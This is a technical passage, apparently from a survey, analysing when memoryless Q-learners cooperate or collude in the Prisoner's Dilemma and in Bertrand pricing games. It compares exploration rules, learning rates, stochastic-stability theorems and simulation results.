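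The payoffs 0, 2, 6 and 10 lie exactly on the boundary between the two cases. In the limit, a pair with these payoffs cooperates in a third of the rounds, which would mean about 17 cooperative runs out of 50. The simulations produced 10, and chance alone would cause a shortfall this large a few times in a hundred. The count is a snapshot of pairs that were still switching between cooperation and defection. At the final temperature, a spell of cooperation lasts about 1,500 rounds and a spell of defection about 3,200.

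### At low learning rates, the contrast breaks down

With payoffs of 0, 1, 9 and 10 and α = 0.05, epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann learners were each cooperating at the end of 48 out of 50 runs. With payoffs of 0, 2, 9 and 10, epsilon-greedy learners were cooperating at the end of 13 runs and Boltzmann learners at the end of 1. Lowering the learning rate made cooperation more common under epsilon-greedy exploration and less common under Boltzmann exploration, until the theorems' contrast between the two methods disappeared for the first set of payoffs and reversed for the second.

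Part of the reason is that slow learners do not change their behavior after a single surprise. Suppose the payoffs are 0, 1, 9 and 10, both learners are cooperating, and one of them defects once. At α = 1, the other learner's value for cooperation drops from 9 to 0 and cooperation collapses. At α = 0.05, it drops only to 8.55, while the defector's value for defection rises from 1 to 1.45. Both still prefer to cooperate, so Theorem 2's comparison of one mistake with two no longer applies.

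Slow learning also makes cooperation harder to start. One round of joint cooperation raises a learner's value for cooperation from 0 to 0.45, still below the value of defection. Starting from 0, it takes three such rounds in a row to exceed a defection payoff of 1, and five to exceed a payoff of 2. This probably helps explain why raising v from 1 to 2 cut the number of cooperative Boltzmann runs from 48 to 1. Dolgopolov's later theorem is consistent with this. As *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) summarizes it, memoryless Boltzmann learners can cooperate only if they learn fast enough.

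### Fixed and fading exploration

The 48 epsilon-greedy runs don't contradict Theorem 2, which assumes a learning rate of 1. But Xu and Zhao later proved that mutual defection is also the only outcome that remains at lower learning rates as a fixed ε goes to 0. Reconciling that result with the simulations requires comparing how the theorems and the simulations treat exploration.

The theorems assume a fixed ε or T, which gives the pair time to make even the rarest mistake many times. In the simulations, exploration falls while the learners play, and the run then stops. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) call the first approach persistent exploration and the second decaying exploration. Persistent exploration lets a learner keep adapting but prevents it from settling completely. A learner can settle if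 its exploration decays, but it adapts more and more slowly.

In *Learned Collusion* (2023), pairs of Q-learners with a fixed ε and a fixed learning rate fairly often moved from mutual defection to cooperation within 10,000 rounds, but they soon fell back into defection.

If exploration decays too fast, play can get stuck in one state. Suppose two learners with α = 1 are in the cooperative state when ε is 0.1, and ε then shrinks by a tenth every round. The chance that neither ever defects again is about 36%. In that case exploration dies out before a random defection ends their cooperation, and they cooperate forever, although at any small fixed ε they would spend nearly all their time defecting.

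Chica and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for epsilon-greedy firms that set prices. If the values of ε over all rounds add up to a finite number, every firm eventually stops exploring for good. The firms then keep a high price forever if it has the highest Q-value when exploration ends and the alternatives' Q-values are low enough. They can also settle permanently on the competitive price in the same way, so the outcome depends on what they happened to try while exploring. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar effect in their trained pricing algorithms. As ε fell, the algorithms visited fewer and fewer situations, and their estimates for the rest stayed at the starting values or were based on only a few samples.

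To keep escaping from mutual defection at α = 1, a pair of learners needs ε to fall no faster than about 1/√n, where n counts a learner's visits to a state. Singh and colleagues show that a single learner can set ε to c/n, with c between 0 and 1. These values add up to infinity, so the learner keeps trying every action, though ever more rarely. But a pair escapes only if both learners make a mistake in the same round, which has probability c²/(4n²) under this schedule. Over all rounds these probabilities add up to less than one half, so the pair would eventually stop escaping, even though each learner would keep exploring forever.

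Game theorists have faced the same difficulty in models of evolving populations. Robles (1998), in *Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates*, found that the usual long-run prediction still holds when mutation rates decline if the process never gets permanently stuck, but that the conditions for this become stricter as the population grows. Pak (2008), in *Stochastic stability and time-dependent mutations*, proved that a limiting distribution exists if the rate of mistakes declines slowly enough and its variation is finite.

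For Boltzmann learners, the safe schedule is logarithmic. If T = c/log(1 + t), the probability of choosing an action whose Q-value is d below the best is about (1 + t)^(−d/c), and these probabilities add up to infinity only if c is at least d. *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* gives the corresponding threshold for simulated annealing, an optimisation method that escapes poor solutions by occasionally making random moves in the wrong direction. There, c must be at least the depth of the deepest trap. With payoffs of 0, 1, 9 and 10 and α = 1, the trap of mutual defection has depth 2(v − u) = 2.

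Waltman and Kaymak's schedules are geometric and would eventually violate all these conditions. The values of ε, for example, have a finite sum of about 100,000. But the violations matter little within 500,000 rounds. The final temperature is 0.498, still well above the 0.152 that the logarithmic schedule with c = 2 would have reached by then.

Freezing cannot explain the 48 epsilon-greedy runs either. Even if both learners in one of those pairs had cooperated whenever they were not exploring during the last 100,000 rounds, each would still have defected at random about 580 times. At α = 0.05, about 43 defections against a cooperating partner are enough to raise a learner's value for defection from 1 to above 9, at which point it starts to defect by choice. Cooperation must therefore have broken down repeatedly and recovered each time, a process that *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous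 Collusion* later analysed. The more likely reason these runs appear to conflict with Xu and Zhao's theorem is that, for learners this slow, an ε of 0.0067 is still far from the limit the theorem describes.

### How robust the results are

Waltman and Kaymak call their theoretical results "quite robust" and write that the learning rate can be lower than 1 "without affecting Q-learning's ability to cooperate in an essential way". Their tables support this for the claim that mattered most to them, that memoryless Boltzmann learners can cooperate at all. With payoffs of 0, 1, 9 and 10, these learners cooperated in at least 48 of 50 runs at every learning rate.

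The theorems are a less reliable guide to which learners will cooperate. Excluding Boltzmann learners on the boundary payoffs, they give a clear prediction for 21 of the settings with a learning rate below 1. In 18 of those, most runs matched the prediction. The three exceptions all have w = 9 and a learning rate of 0.20 or less. In two of them most epsilon-greedy pairs cooperated, and in the third nearly all Boltzmann pairs failed to. Waltman and Kaymak acknowledge that epsilon-greedy learners "sometimes" cooperated when w − v was large and the learning rate was low, but "sometimes" understates 48 runs out of 50. Learning rates around 0.20 were also common in the experiments that the theory was meant to explain.

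The comparison between the rules is also weak because their schedules do not match. At the end of a run with payoffs of 0, 1, 9 and 10 and α = 1, a Boltzmann learner in mutual defection still explored about 35 times as often as an epsilon-greedy learner. Waltman and Kaymak tried only one schedule for each rule, so some of the difference between the tables could come from the speed of cooling.

All four sets of payoffs also have u = 0 and z = 10, so the simulations did not test the predicted effect of u or Theorem 1's most surprising implication, that the temptation to defect makes no difference. Waltman and Kaymak warn that studies of Q-learning may not be very robust if they ignore the influence of the exploration strategy, the learning rate and the payoffs.

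## Other learning rates, discounting and more than two actions

The 2006 theorems cover one game with two actions, a learning rate of 1 and no discounting. Waltman and Kaymak suggested that techniques from evolutionary game theory could extend their analysis to other games. Dolgopolov later used these techniques to analyse the Prisoner's Dilemma at any learning rate, and Xu and Zhao used them to add discounting and games with many actions, such as a market in which two firms each choose among 100 prices. Dolgopolov, Xu and Zhao all looked for the stochastically stable states, a concept that Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 1990.

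### Stochastic stability

The Markov chain P₀ describes two learners who never explore. It eventually enters a *recurrent class*, a set of states that it cannot leave and in which it can reach every state from every other. If a recurrent class has only one state, that state is an *absorbing state*. If P₀ has several recurrent classes, the one it enters depends on its starting state and sometimes on chance.

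Now let the learners explore at a small rate ε, and call the new chain P_ε. The method requires three things of it:

- It can get from every state to every other.
- Its transition probabilities approach those of P₀ as ε goes to 0.
- Every possible move from a state s to a state s′ has a cost c(s, s′) of zero or more, and the probability of the move shrinks in proportion to ε^c(s, s′).

The first requirement gives P_ε a unique long-run distribution μ_ε, where μ_ε(s) is the share of rounds the pair spends in state s. A state s is stochastically stable if μ_ε(s) has a positive limit as ε goes to 0.

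A theorem that Young published in 1993 identifies the stochastically stable states from the costs alone. The cost of getting from one recurrent class to another is the lowest total cost of the moves on any path from the first to the second. A tree rooted at a class has one arrow from each of the other classes, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The tree's cost is the sum of its arrows' costs. The stochastically stable states are those in the class or classes at the root of the lowest-cost trees, compared across all choices of root.

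The 2006 proof is a small instance of this method. Without exploration, its sixteen-state chain has two recurrent classes, the cooperative state and the defecting state, so the tree rooted at either state is a single arrow from the other. For Boltzmann learners, let ε = exp(−1/T), which goes to 0 as the temperature does. The probability of choosing an action whose Q-value is lower by d is then about exp(−d/T) = ε^d, so the mistake's resistance, the exponent of ε, is d.

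| Rule | Cost of leaving cooperation | Cost of leaving defection |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 1 | 2 |
| Boltzmann | w − v | 2(v − u) |

Both theorems follow from the fact that the stochastically stable state is the one that has the higher cost of leaving. When the two Boltzmann costs are equal, both states are stochastically stable. The pair then cooperates a third of the time, but deriving that figure requires the full calculation, not just the costs.

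### The Prisoner's Dilemma at any learning rate

At a learning rate of 1, each Q-value is one of two payoffs. At lower rates it can take many values in between, so there are more absorbing states. Two learners who cooperate for ever both value cooperation at w, but their values for defection can be anything below w. Two learners who defect for ever value defection at v and cooperation at anything below v.

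With these extra states, the learners can make partial progress towards cooperation and then lose it. Slow learners who are defecting need several rounds of joint cooperation before they cooperate by choice, and both must explore at the same time in each of those rounds. Only one learner has to explore for it to cooperate alone, and doing so lowers its value for cooperation again.

Dolgopolov found a closed-form relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether the players learn to cooperate or defect. His result holds in the limit as the players stop experimenting after sufficient exploration, and it covers a class of algorithms that includes memoryless Q-learning without discounting. According to Xu and Zhao, mutual cooperation can also be stochastically stable under Boltzmann exploration at learning rates below 1 if certain conditions hold, including the sufficiently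 fast learning that Chica and colleagues mention.

Dolgopolov's findings also apply to pairs of learners that explore by different rules. Waltman and Kaymak considered only identical learners, but competing firms may use different software. The sixteen-state chain gives some idea of how a mixed pair behaves at a learning rate of 1. Cooperation ends as soon as either learner defects alone, so the learner more likely to do so limits how long cooperation lasts.

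### Games in which undercutting pays

Xu and Zhao, in the August 2026 version of their paper, study symmetric games for two players with actions numbered from 1 to K. In a market, a higher number stands for a higher price. Write r(k, k′) for the payoff of a player who chooses k against k′. The games satisfy four conditions:

- When both players choose the same action, they earn more the higher it is, so r(1, 1) < r(2, 2) < … < r(K, K).
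- A player who chooses a higher action than the opponent gets a fixed losing payoff, which is below all of these.
- For every action k above 1, some lower action earns more against k than k itself does.
- A higher action by the opponent never lowers a player's payoff.

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose action 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the case with K = 2, where action 1 is defection and the losing payoff is u. The class also includes sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays its own bid, the other bid or a mixture of the two.

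Xu and Zhao simulate Bertrand competition, in which firms compete by setting prices. Two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make and is worth 1 to buyers. Each chooses one of 100 evenly spaced prices from 0.1 to 1. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, and firms with equal prices share it. If both charge 1, each earns 0.5 a round, but a firm that slightly undercuts the other earns almost 1. In the Nash equilibrium, both charge 0.1 and each earns 0.05.

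The learners have no memory of past play, but they discount the future instead of ignoring it. As there is only one state, the general Q-learning rule becomes

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α [ r + γ max Q(a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the learner's own current Q-values. A learner that keeps earning r from its highest-valued action will come to value that action at r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, two firms that always charge 1 value that price at 0.5/0.1 = 5. Xu and Zhao also assume that Q-values lie on a fine grid, as they do in any computer, which keeps the Markov chain finite.

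### Where play settles without exploration

Xu and Zhao first prove that, without exploration, every recurrent class in these games is an absorbing state in which both players choose the same action forever. The players cannot keep choosing different actions, because the loser's value for its action falls until its value for action 1 is higher. They also cannot alternate forever between two shared actions, because switching would require a round in which they choose different actions.

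The players can settle on any of the K actions, as long as both value the same action a at r(a, a)/(1 − γ) and every other action at less. Two firms that have stopped exploring can therefore for ever charge the monopoly price, the Nash price or any price in between.

Dolgopolov had stated a more general result, which Xu and Zhao show to be false. It concerned games that players can solve by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions. In all such games, according to Dolgopolov, every recurrent class is a single state. The counterexample has two actions for the row player and three for the column player, with the row player's payoff first:

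| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **a₂** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a₁ is better than a₂ in every column, and b₃ is better than b₁ and b₂ in both rows, which leaves only a₁ and b₃. But if the column player values b₁ and b₂ at 2 and b₃ at 1, and the row player plays a₁, the column player earns 2 from either b₁ or b₂ and keeps choosing between them at random. The row player earns sometimes 3 and sometimes 2, so its value for a₁ never settles. Without exploration, the column player never finds out that it would earn 3 from b₃. The example depends on a tie between two actions, and it doesn't affect the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Xu and Zhao's own proposition covers that game.

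### Only the Nash state is stochastically stable

Xu and Zhao then let the learners explore. They assume that any deviation by one player has a probability of order ε and any simultaneous deviation by both has a probability of order ε², as under the epsilon-greedy rule. Their main theorem is that, for all games in the class, all discount factors below 1 and all positive learning rates, the only stochastically stable state is the *Nash state*. In this state, both players choose action 1 and correctly value each alternative at the losing payoff now followed by the Nash payoff forever. As exploration becomes rarer, the share of rounds in which the players collude goes to zero.

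The proof uses the facts that leaving the Nash state takes at least two simultaneous mistakes, and that from every other absorbing state, a chain of absorbing states leads to the Nash state with a single mistake at each step.

The lowest-resistance tree rooted at any other state S can be redrawn to follow the chain from S to the Nash state. Each new arrow has resistance 1, the minimum for any arrow, so replacing old arrows does not raise the total. S was the root and had no arrow, so giving it one adds 1. The Nash state becomes the root and loses its arrow, which subtracts at least 2. The new tree therefore has lower total resistance than the old one, so S cannot be stochastically stable.

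### Inflated values and interrupted price wars

Such a chain does not necessarily exist. The argument that firms will take turns undercutting each other down to the Nash price assumes that a firm that wins the market always learns to value its new price more highly. Q-learners with a positive discount factor can instead learn to value that price less, because exploration inflates their values for low prices.

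Suppose that γ = 0.9, α = 0.15, and both firms charge 1, which they value at 5. One firm tries a price of 0.1, which it values at 0.5. It captures the whole market but earns only 0.1. The update moves the value of charging 0.1 towards 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, a target calculated as if the firm will return to its best action in the next round. The value therefore rises from 0.5 to 1.115. But a firm that always charged 0.1 would earn a discounted total of at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, even if it always had the whole market.

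If a later price war lowers the values of the other prices enough, the firm will start to charge 0.1 by choice. It wins every sale but earns less than the inflated value of 0.1 implies, so that value falls until another price has a higher one. The rival, which has been losing sales, also abandons its price. Both firms jump to higher prices and the undercutting begins again. Economists call this pattern of gradual cuts and sudden increases an Edgeworth cycle.

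Prices can cycle, but Xu and Zhao show that the firms' values for those prices do not. While a firm charges one price by choice, its values for all other prices stay the same. It abandons that price only once that price's value has dropped below one of the others, and therefore below its level when the firm adopted it. Each interrupted price war removes some of the inflation. Their proof ranks the absorbing states by how close they are to the Nash state. It compares one firm's values for the lowest prices first, and the prices the firms charge only if those values are equal. Dolgopolov could compare actions first, because two learners who have settled on defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma have no lower action to abandon.

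### How long collusion lasts

The proof constructs a chain in which only one firm explores. This is enough for the theorem, which requires a low-resistance path but not a likely one. When both firms explore, they keep trying unprofitable low prices, which restores the inflation that the price wars had removed.

To measure the delay, Xu and Zhao simulated the market with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ until it reached the Nash equilibrium. They counted time in units of 1/ε rounds, in which each firm explores once on average, and used a formula for the long stretches between explorations. An ε of 10⁻⁵ gave nearly the same times in these units. They ran each of 960 parameter combinations 100 times and repeated everything with restrictions on what the firms could try when exploring. The table gives the average convergence times for four of these arrangements.

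| What the firms try when exploring | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both try any price at random | 260 | 1,700 | 6.1 billion |
| One tries any price, the other never explores | 500 | 2,100 | 140,000 |
| One tries any price, the other only its best reply | 16 | 57 | 5,100 |
| Both try only their best reply | 49 | 560 | 84,000 |

The first row leaves out 71 combinations that took too long to measure. Even the median of 1,700 units is 170 million rounds at ε = 10⁻⁵. If one firm stops exploring altogether, this prevents the extreme delays but does not speed up the typical case. This can happen in practice when a new firm enters a market where the incumbent has finished exploring. The best-reply rows are useful mainly for isolating the cause, since a firm that knew its best reply would have little need for Q-learning.

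Xu and Zhao explain the delays with a random walk. The pair starts L steps away from the Nash state. Each exploration takes it one step closer with probability p, one step back with probability q, and otherwise leaves it in place. At the far end it cannot move back any further. The expected time to arrive is

L/(p − q) + [q/(p − q)²] × [(q/p)^L − 1],

if p and q differ. With L = 50, p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, this comes to 480. If p and q trade places, it comes to about 19 billion. Doubling L to 100 raises the first figure to 980 and the second to about 10¹⁹. When forward steps are more likely, the time grows roughly in proportion to the distance, and when backward steps are more likely, it grows exponentially.

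The learning rate and the discount factor affect both the length and the direction of the walk. Xu and Zhao split each update into two parts, one reflecting the latest payoff, with weight α(1 − γ), and the other reflecting the value of the best action, with weight αγ. The walk is longer when α(1 − γ) is smaller. As αγ grows, each unprofitable trial restores more inflation and, if both firms explore at random, backward steps eventually become more likely than forward ones.

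Raising γ therefore lengthens the walk and makes forward steps less likely, and convergence times grow faster than exponentially. Lowering α also lengthens the walk but makes forward steps more likely. With γ at 0.25 or 0.5, lowering α always slowed convergence. With γ at 0.75, convergence time first rose as α fell, then dropped sharply once forward steps became more likely than backward ones, and then rose again as the walk grew longer.

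The random walk reduces two tables of 100 Q-values to one distance, and Xu and Zhao had to assume which weight governs which part of the walk. The model still predicted convergence times well for parameters outside the range they used to fit it. Its predictions were least accurate when one firm never explored and the other tried only its best reply, because there is then little randomness to model.

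### Boltzmann learners with many actions

The theorem excludes Boltzmann exploration, under which the weight of a mistake is the gap between the two Q-values rather than always 1. The same market, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.15, shows how much this difference matters.

In the Nash state, each firm values a price of 0.1 at 0.5 and every other price at 0.45. If both happen to try a price of 1 in the same round, each earns 0.5 and raises its value for that price from 0.45 to 0.525. That is now its highest value, so both firms keep charging 1, and the value climbs to 5. Reaching full collusion therefore takes two mistakes, each across a gap of 0.05, for a total of 0.1. To break it, one firm must choose a price it values at 0.5 or less over one it values at 5, a gap of at least 4.5. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, where the size of the gap doesn't matter, the first transition would take two mistakes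 and the second could begin with one.

These figures show that the Nash state is not stochastically stable for Boltzmann learners in this market. The lowest-resistance tree rooted at the Nash state can be turned into a tree rooted at the collusive state by adding an arrow from the Nash state to the collusive state and deleting the arrow that leaves the collusive state. This adds at most 0.1 to the total resistance and removes at least 4.5, so the new tree has lower resistance. A positive discount factor makes the difference larger. With γ = 0, the resistance to entering collusion would still be 0.1, but the resistance to leaving it would be only 0.45.

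This collusive state may not be stochastically stable, since some other state might have a tree with even lower resistance. Which states are stochastically stable for memoryless Boltzmann learners with more than two actions remains an open problem. In this market, an absorbing state consists of a shared price and, for each firm, 99 other Q-values that can be almost anything below the firm's highest. Under Boltzmann exploration, the resistance of every move depends on those values. Xu and Zhao call the analysis "substantially more complex" and leave it out. In a companion paper, also from 2026, they extend their approach to firms that choose quantities and to markets in which the firm with the higher price keeps some of its customers.

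Two other recent results come close to the open problem. Chica and colleagues consider any number of firms, any finite set of prices and softmax exploration, but their firms remember the previous round's prices and eventually stop exploring. If all Q-values start at zero, the firms have a positive probability of charging the same high price in every exploratory round and so never learning that undercutting is profitable. This gives a lower bound on the probability that they lock in that price. As in Chica and colleagues' epsilon-greedy result, the firms can also lock in the competitive price, and the bound does not determine how often each outcome occurs.

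Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, determine which outcomes are stochastically stable when exploration depends on payoffs. Their players form beliefs about their opponents' strategies, respond almost optimally to those beliefs and test them against what they observe. A player may still replace a belief that passes the test, but is less likely to do so the higher its expected payoff. The player with the lowest expected payoff is therefore the most likely to upset the current outcome, so the stochastically stable outcomes are the approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player does best. When firms repeatedly choose quantities, all of these outcomes are collusive, provided that the firms are patient, remember enough past rounds and observe each other accurately. Their collusion is an approximate equilibrium because they can condition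 their actions on past play. The theorem does not apply to memoryless Q-learners, which collude without being in equilibrium.

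## Cooperation under epsilon-greedy exploration when learning is slow

Xu and Zhao's theorem shows that epsilon-greedy learners stop colluding as exploration becomes rarer. Yet in one setting of the 2006 simulations, slow epsilon-greedy learners were cooperating at the end of 48 of the 50 runs. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza explain how this can happen in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. When the exploration rate is fixed and the learning rate goes to 0, memoryless learners can cycle between cooperation and defection, spending at least half their time cooperating.

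### A game with one parameter

Each of two players has $2 and decides whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. A player who keeps the $2 still gets half the pool. Investing counts as cooperation, so the payoffs are

u = g, v = 2, w = 2g, z = 2 + g.

Defecting earns a player 2 − g more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. As g approaches 2, this advantage shrinks to zero, while the gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, 2(g − 1), grows.

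At g = 1.8 the payoffs are 1.8, 2, 3.6 and 3.8. Subtracting 1.8 from each and multiplying by 5 gives 0, 1, 9 and 10, the payoffs of the game in which the 48 pairs cooperated. The difference in scale does not affect epsilon-greedy learners if their starting Q-values are adjusted to match.

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated the game with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9 for 100,000 rounds. The learners started "optimistically", with Q-values above the value of permanent mutual cooperation. Pairs settled on mutual defection only when g was low. When g was high, they mostly cooperated, with short and irregular spells of defection.

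### How the estimates fall and recover together

With ε = 0.1, a learner takes its preferred action in 95% of rounds and the other action in 5%, so it updates the preferred action's Q-value nineteen times as often as the other's. This imbalance causes the cycles. The following steps use g = 1.8 and the settings above, and ignore the partner's exploration, which would lower the values slightly.

1. Learners A and B both cooperate, and each values cooperation at w/(1 − γ) = 36. About once in 20 rounds a learner explores by defecting and gets 3.8, which moves its value for defection towards 3.8 + 0.9 × 36 = 36.2. That value creeps upwards and eventually passes 36.
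2. Suppose that A gets there first and starts to defect by choice. B is still cooperating and now gets only 1.8, so its value for cooperation falls by about 0.09 a round. B's value for defection has been creeping up as well and is not far behind, so B soon defects too.
3. While both defect, each gets 2 a round, and its value for defection falls by about 0.08 a round. Its value for cooperation barely moves, because it tries cooperation only once in 20 rounds.
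4. Before long, cooperation has the higher value again for both learners, and both go back to it.

Throughout, A hardly ever cooperates while B defects, so it never learns how low the payoff from doing so is. B cooperates while A defects for a few rounds, but it learns slowly, so its estimate of the value of cooperating stays high.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this process *spontaneous coupling*. The learners explore independently, but each one's payoffs depend on both actions, so their estimates rise and fall together. The result looks like a cartel whose members cannot observe each other well and punish suspected cheating with occasional price wars, although neither learner is punishing the other.

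Coupling requires a learner to update some Q-values faster than others. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if every player has a dominant action and keeps trying all its actions, a learner that updates all its Q-values equally fast learns its dominant action, even against opponents that use other algorithms. A learner can update this way if it can work out what the action it did not take would have earned, which is the same remedy that Xu and Zhao found.

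### The limit of slow learning

The cycles are random, which makes them hard to analyse directly. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore imagine that the learners play n times as often and that each update is only 1/n as large. As n grows, luck averages out and the Q-values follow a smooth path set by their expected changes. Banchio and Mantegazza chose this method, which goes back to a 1970 theorem by Thomas Kurtz, because it approximates the whole course of learning and not only its end. While both learners prefer cooperation, each one's Q-values obey

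dQ(C)/dt = α(1 − ε/2) [ (1 − ε/2)w + (ε/2)u − (1 − γ)Q(C) ]

dQ(D)/dt = α(ε/2) [ (1 − ε/2)z + (ε/2)v + γQ(C) − Q(D) ].

The factors in front of the square brackets are the two unequal update speeds. The payoffs inside the brackets are averages over the partner's exploration. A similar pair of equations holds while both prefer defection.

For their main result, Banchio and Mantegazza assume that the two learners start with identical Q-values. The equations keep them identical, so one pair of Q-values describes both learners. The path can end either at mutual defection or at a point on the line where cooperation and defection have equal Q-values. On part of this line, the equations push the path back from both sides, so it slides along the line until it comes to rest. The cycles seen in the simulations are reduced to this single point, where the learners are indifferent between the two actions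 and divide their time between them.

The share of time the learners spend cooperating depends on how fast each one's value for defection rises and falls. At the resting point for g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, this value rises by about 0.0005 a round while both cooperate and falls by about 0.067 a round while both defect. These changes cancel if the learners cooperate for about 134 rounds for each round of defection, or 99.3% of the time.

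The cooperative resting point exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

With more exploration than this, every starting point leads to mutual defection, because the learners find out too quickly that defection pays. With less, the starting Q-values decide which of the two ends the pair reaches. Banchio and Mantegazza's formula for the share of time spent cooperating simplifies to

½ + √(1 − ε(1 − ε/2)g/(g − 1)) / (2(1 − ε)).

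This share is one half at the threshold and approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. The discount factor does not appear in it.

Neither paper applies the 2006 condition for Boltzmann learners to this game. Under that condition, mutual cooperation requires w − v > 2(v − u), which here means 2(g − 1) > 2(2 − g), or g > 1.5. The table compares the conditions, with all figures calculated from the formulas.

| g | u, v, w, z | Cycles possible for ε below | Time cooperating at ε = 0.1, slow learning | Boltzmann learners, α = 1, γ = 0, T → 0 |
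|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2, 2, 2.4, 3.2 | 0.18 | 86% | defection |
| 1.4 | 1.4, 2, 2.8, 3.4 | 0.35 | 95% | defection |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 2, 3, 3.5 | 0.42 | 97% | one third cooperation |
| 1.6 | 1.6, 2, 3.2, 3.6 | 0.50 | 98% | cooperation |
| 1.8 | 1.8, 2, 3.6, 3.8 | 0.67 | 99% | cooperation |

At ε = 0.1, the cycles can occur for any g above about 1.1. If the approximation is right, slow epsilon-greedy learners can therefore cooperate in games where the Boltzmann learners of 2006 would defect. Unlike the Boltzmann learners, though, they need a favourable start to cooperate.

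The assumption of identical starting values is strong. Without it, the equations behave chaotically for many settings. Banchio and Mantegazza argue from simulations that the chaotic paths stay near the line of equal Q-values and have similar averages. The formula for time spent cooperating also fits their simulations well.

### Xu and Zhao's test

Xu and Zhao simulated the same family of games with other settings. Each run lasted 500/(αε) rounds, which is 100,000 rounds at Banchio and Mantegazza's settings and 10 billion at the slowest. They measured how often cooperation was a learner's preferred action in the last fifth of each run.

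| Change | Settings held fixed | Prediction of the approximation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε from 0.1 to 10⁻⁵ | α = 0.05, γ = 0.99 | more cooperation, starting at lower g | less cooperation for g up to 1.6, and hardly any below that |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.01 | α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 | no change | much less cooperation for g up to 1.6 |
| α from 0.05 to 0.005 | γ = 0.99, ε = 10⁻⁵ | closer fit, so cooperation at almost any g | cooperation only from about g = 1.8 |

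The first comparison is the cleanest because only the number of rounds between explorations differs. Xu and Zhao's run lengths give a learner about 10,000 explorations per run, whether ε is 0.1 or 10⁻⁵, and the learning rate is the same. When explorations are far apart, cooperation at moderate g disappears.

Even the cooperation that remained at high g may have been temporary. Xu and Zhao also ran pairs with ε = 10⁻⁵ until they reached the Nash equilibrium. At α = 0.005, pairs ended in mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where, with payoffs rescaled so that u is 0, defecting against a cooperator yields only 7% more than cooperating. Cooperation between learners like these is metastable, so it can last a long time before giving way to defection.

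The time to reach defection rose steeply with g. Xu and Zhao argue that exploration brings a pair of learners closer to equilibrium when the move being tried is clearly profitable. When the profit is tiny, an exploratory defection mostly inflates the estimate for defection, much as happened with unprofitable low prices in their market with 100 prices. A higher learning rate always shortened the time to defection at g = 1.4, but at g = 1.6 the effect changed direction as the rate increased, as it had in the market.

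Xu and Zhao conclude that spontaneous coupling is "the appearance rather than the essence" of memoryless collusion. In their view, the Q-values drift towards the Nash state while the cycles continue, as they did in the market. This account fits the runs with rare exploration well. Xu and Zhao accept that the approximation matches at ε = 0.1 and a high discount factor, where Banchio and Mantegazza ran their simulations.

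### Which limit comes first

The two results need not contradict each other, because they take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza fix ε and let α go to 0. Each exploration then changes a Q-value very little, and both learners explore many times before either one's estimates have moved far. The random differences between their explorations average out, so learners that start with the same Q-values continue to have similar ones.

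Xu and Zhao fix α and let ε go to 0. Each exploration then changes a Q-value by an amount that doesn't shrink with ε, only one learner explores at a time, and the pair settles completely before the next exploration. Two learners that start alike differ as soon as one of them explores alone, and later explorations may not cancel the difference. If it grows, one learner can return to cooperation while the other is still defecting, which lowers the first learner's Q-value for cooperation. Once both learners' Q-values for cooperation are below the value of permanent defection, they can leave mutual defection only by exploring at the same time.

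A rough calculation shows that the simulations are closer to the limit in which exploration is rare relative to learning. At α = 0.005, about 200 updates move a Q-value most of the way to a fixed target. At ε = 10⁻⁵, a learner explores on average once in 100,000 rounds, so its explorations are isolated and do not average out. For many of them to fall within 1/α rounds, α would have to be far below 10⁻⁵. The third comparison therefore doesn't refute the approximation in the limit for which Banchio and Mantegazza derived it, but it does show that making learning ten times slower can take a pair further from the predicted behaviour. This is a concern for anyone who uses the approximation at realistic settings.

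The effect of the discount factor needs another explanation, since exploration stayed at 0.1 in that comparison. A remark in Compte's (2023) *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, an earlier version of *Learned Collusion*, may provide one. Every update includes γ times the learner's highest Q-value, which keeps its values for the two actions close together if it explores often enough. Such a learner soon switches to defection when its partner defects, so their actions stay synchronized. When γ is near 0, the two values can drift further apart, and one learner may keep cooperating with a defector for longer. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the drop in cooperation.

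Long-run behavior at ordinary settings also remains open. Kurtz's theorem guarantees a good approximation over any fixed stretch of time if α is small enough, but not over an unlimited number of rounds at a given α. As long as α is positive, chance can move a pair from the cooperative cycles to mutual defection or back, and the position of the two resting points does not determine where the pair spends more of its time. Xu and Zhao's theorem settles this question only as ε goes to 0. Neither result establishes whether the cycles last forever or are a long metastable phase for a pair with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, and neither covers the case in which α and ε shrink together.

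### Starting from defection

Banchio and Mantegazza's optimistic learners start with high value estimates for both actions, whereas Compte's start in mutual defection, with payoffs u = −0.5, v = 1, w = 2 and z = 2.5. At ε = 0.1, the estimated chance that a pair escaped mutual defection within 10,000 rounds was 92% with a learning rate of 0.5, 20% with 0.3 and zero with 0.1. Slow learning therefore helps to sustain defection as well as cooperation. Compte points out that escape is impossible in the continuous-time limit because feedback is instantaneous and the two learners never explore at the same moment.

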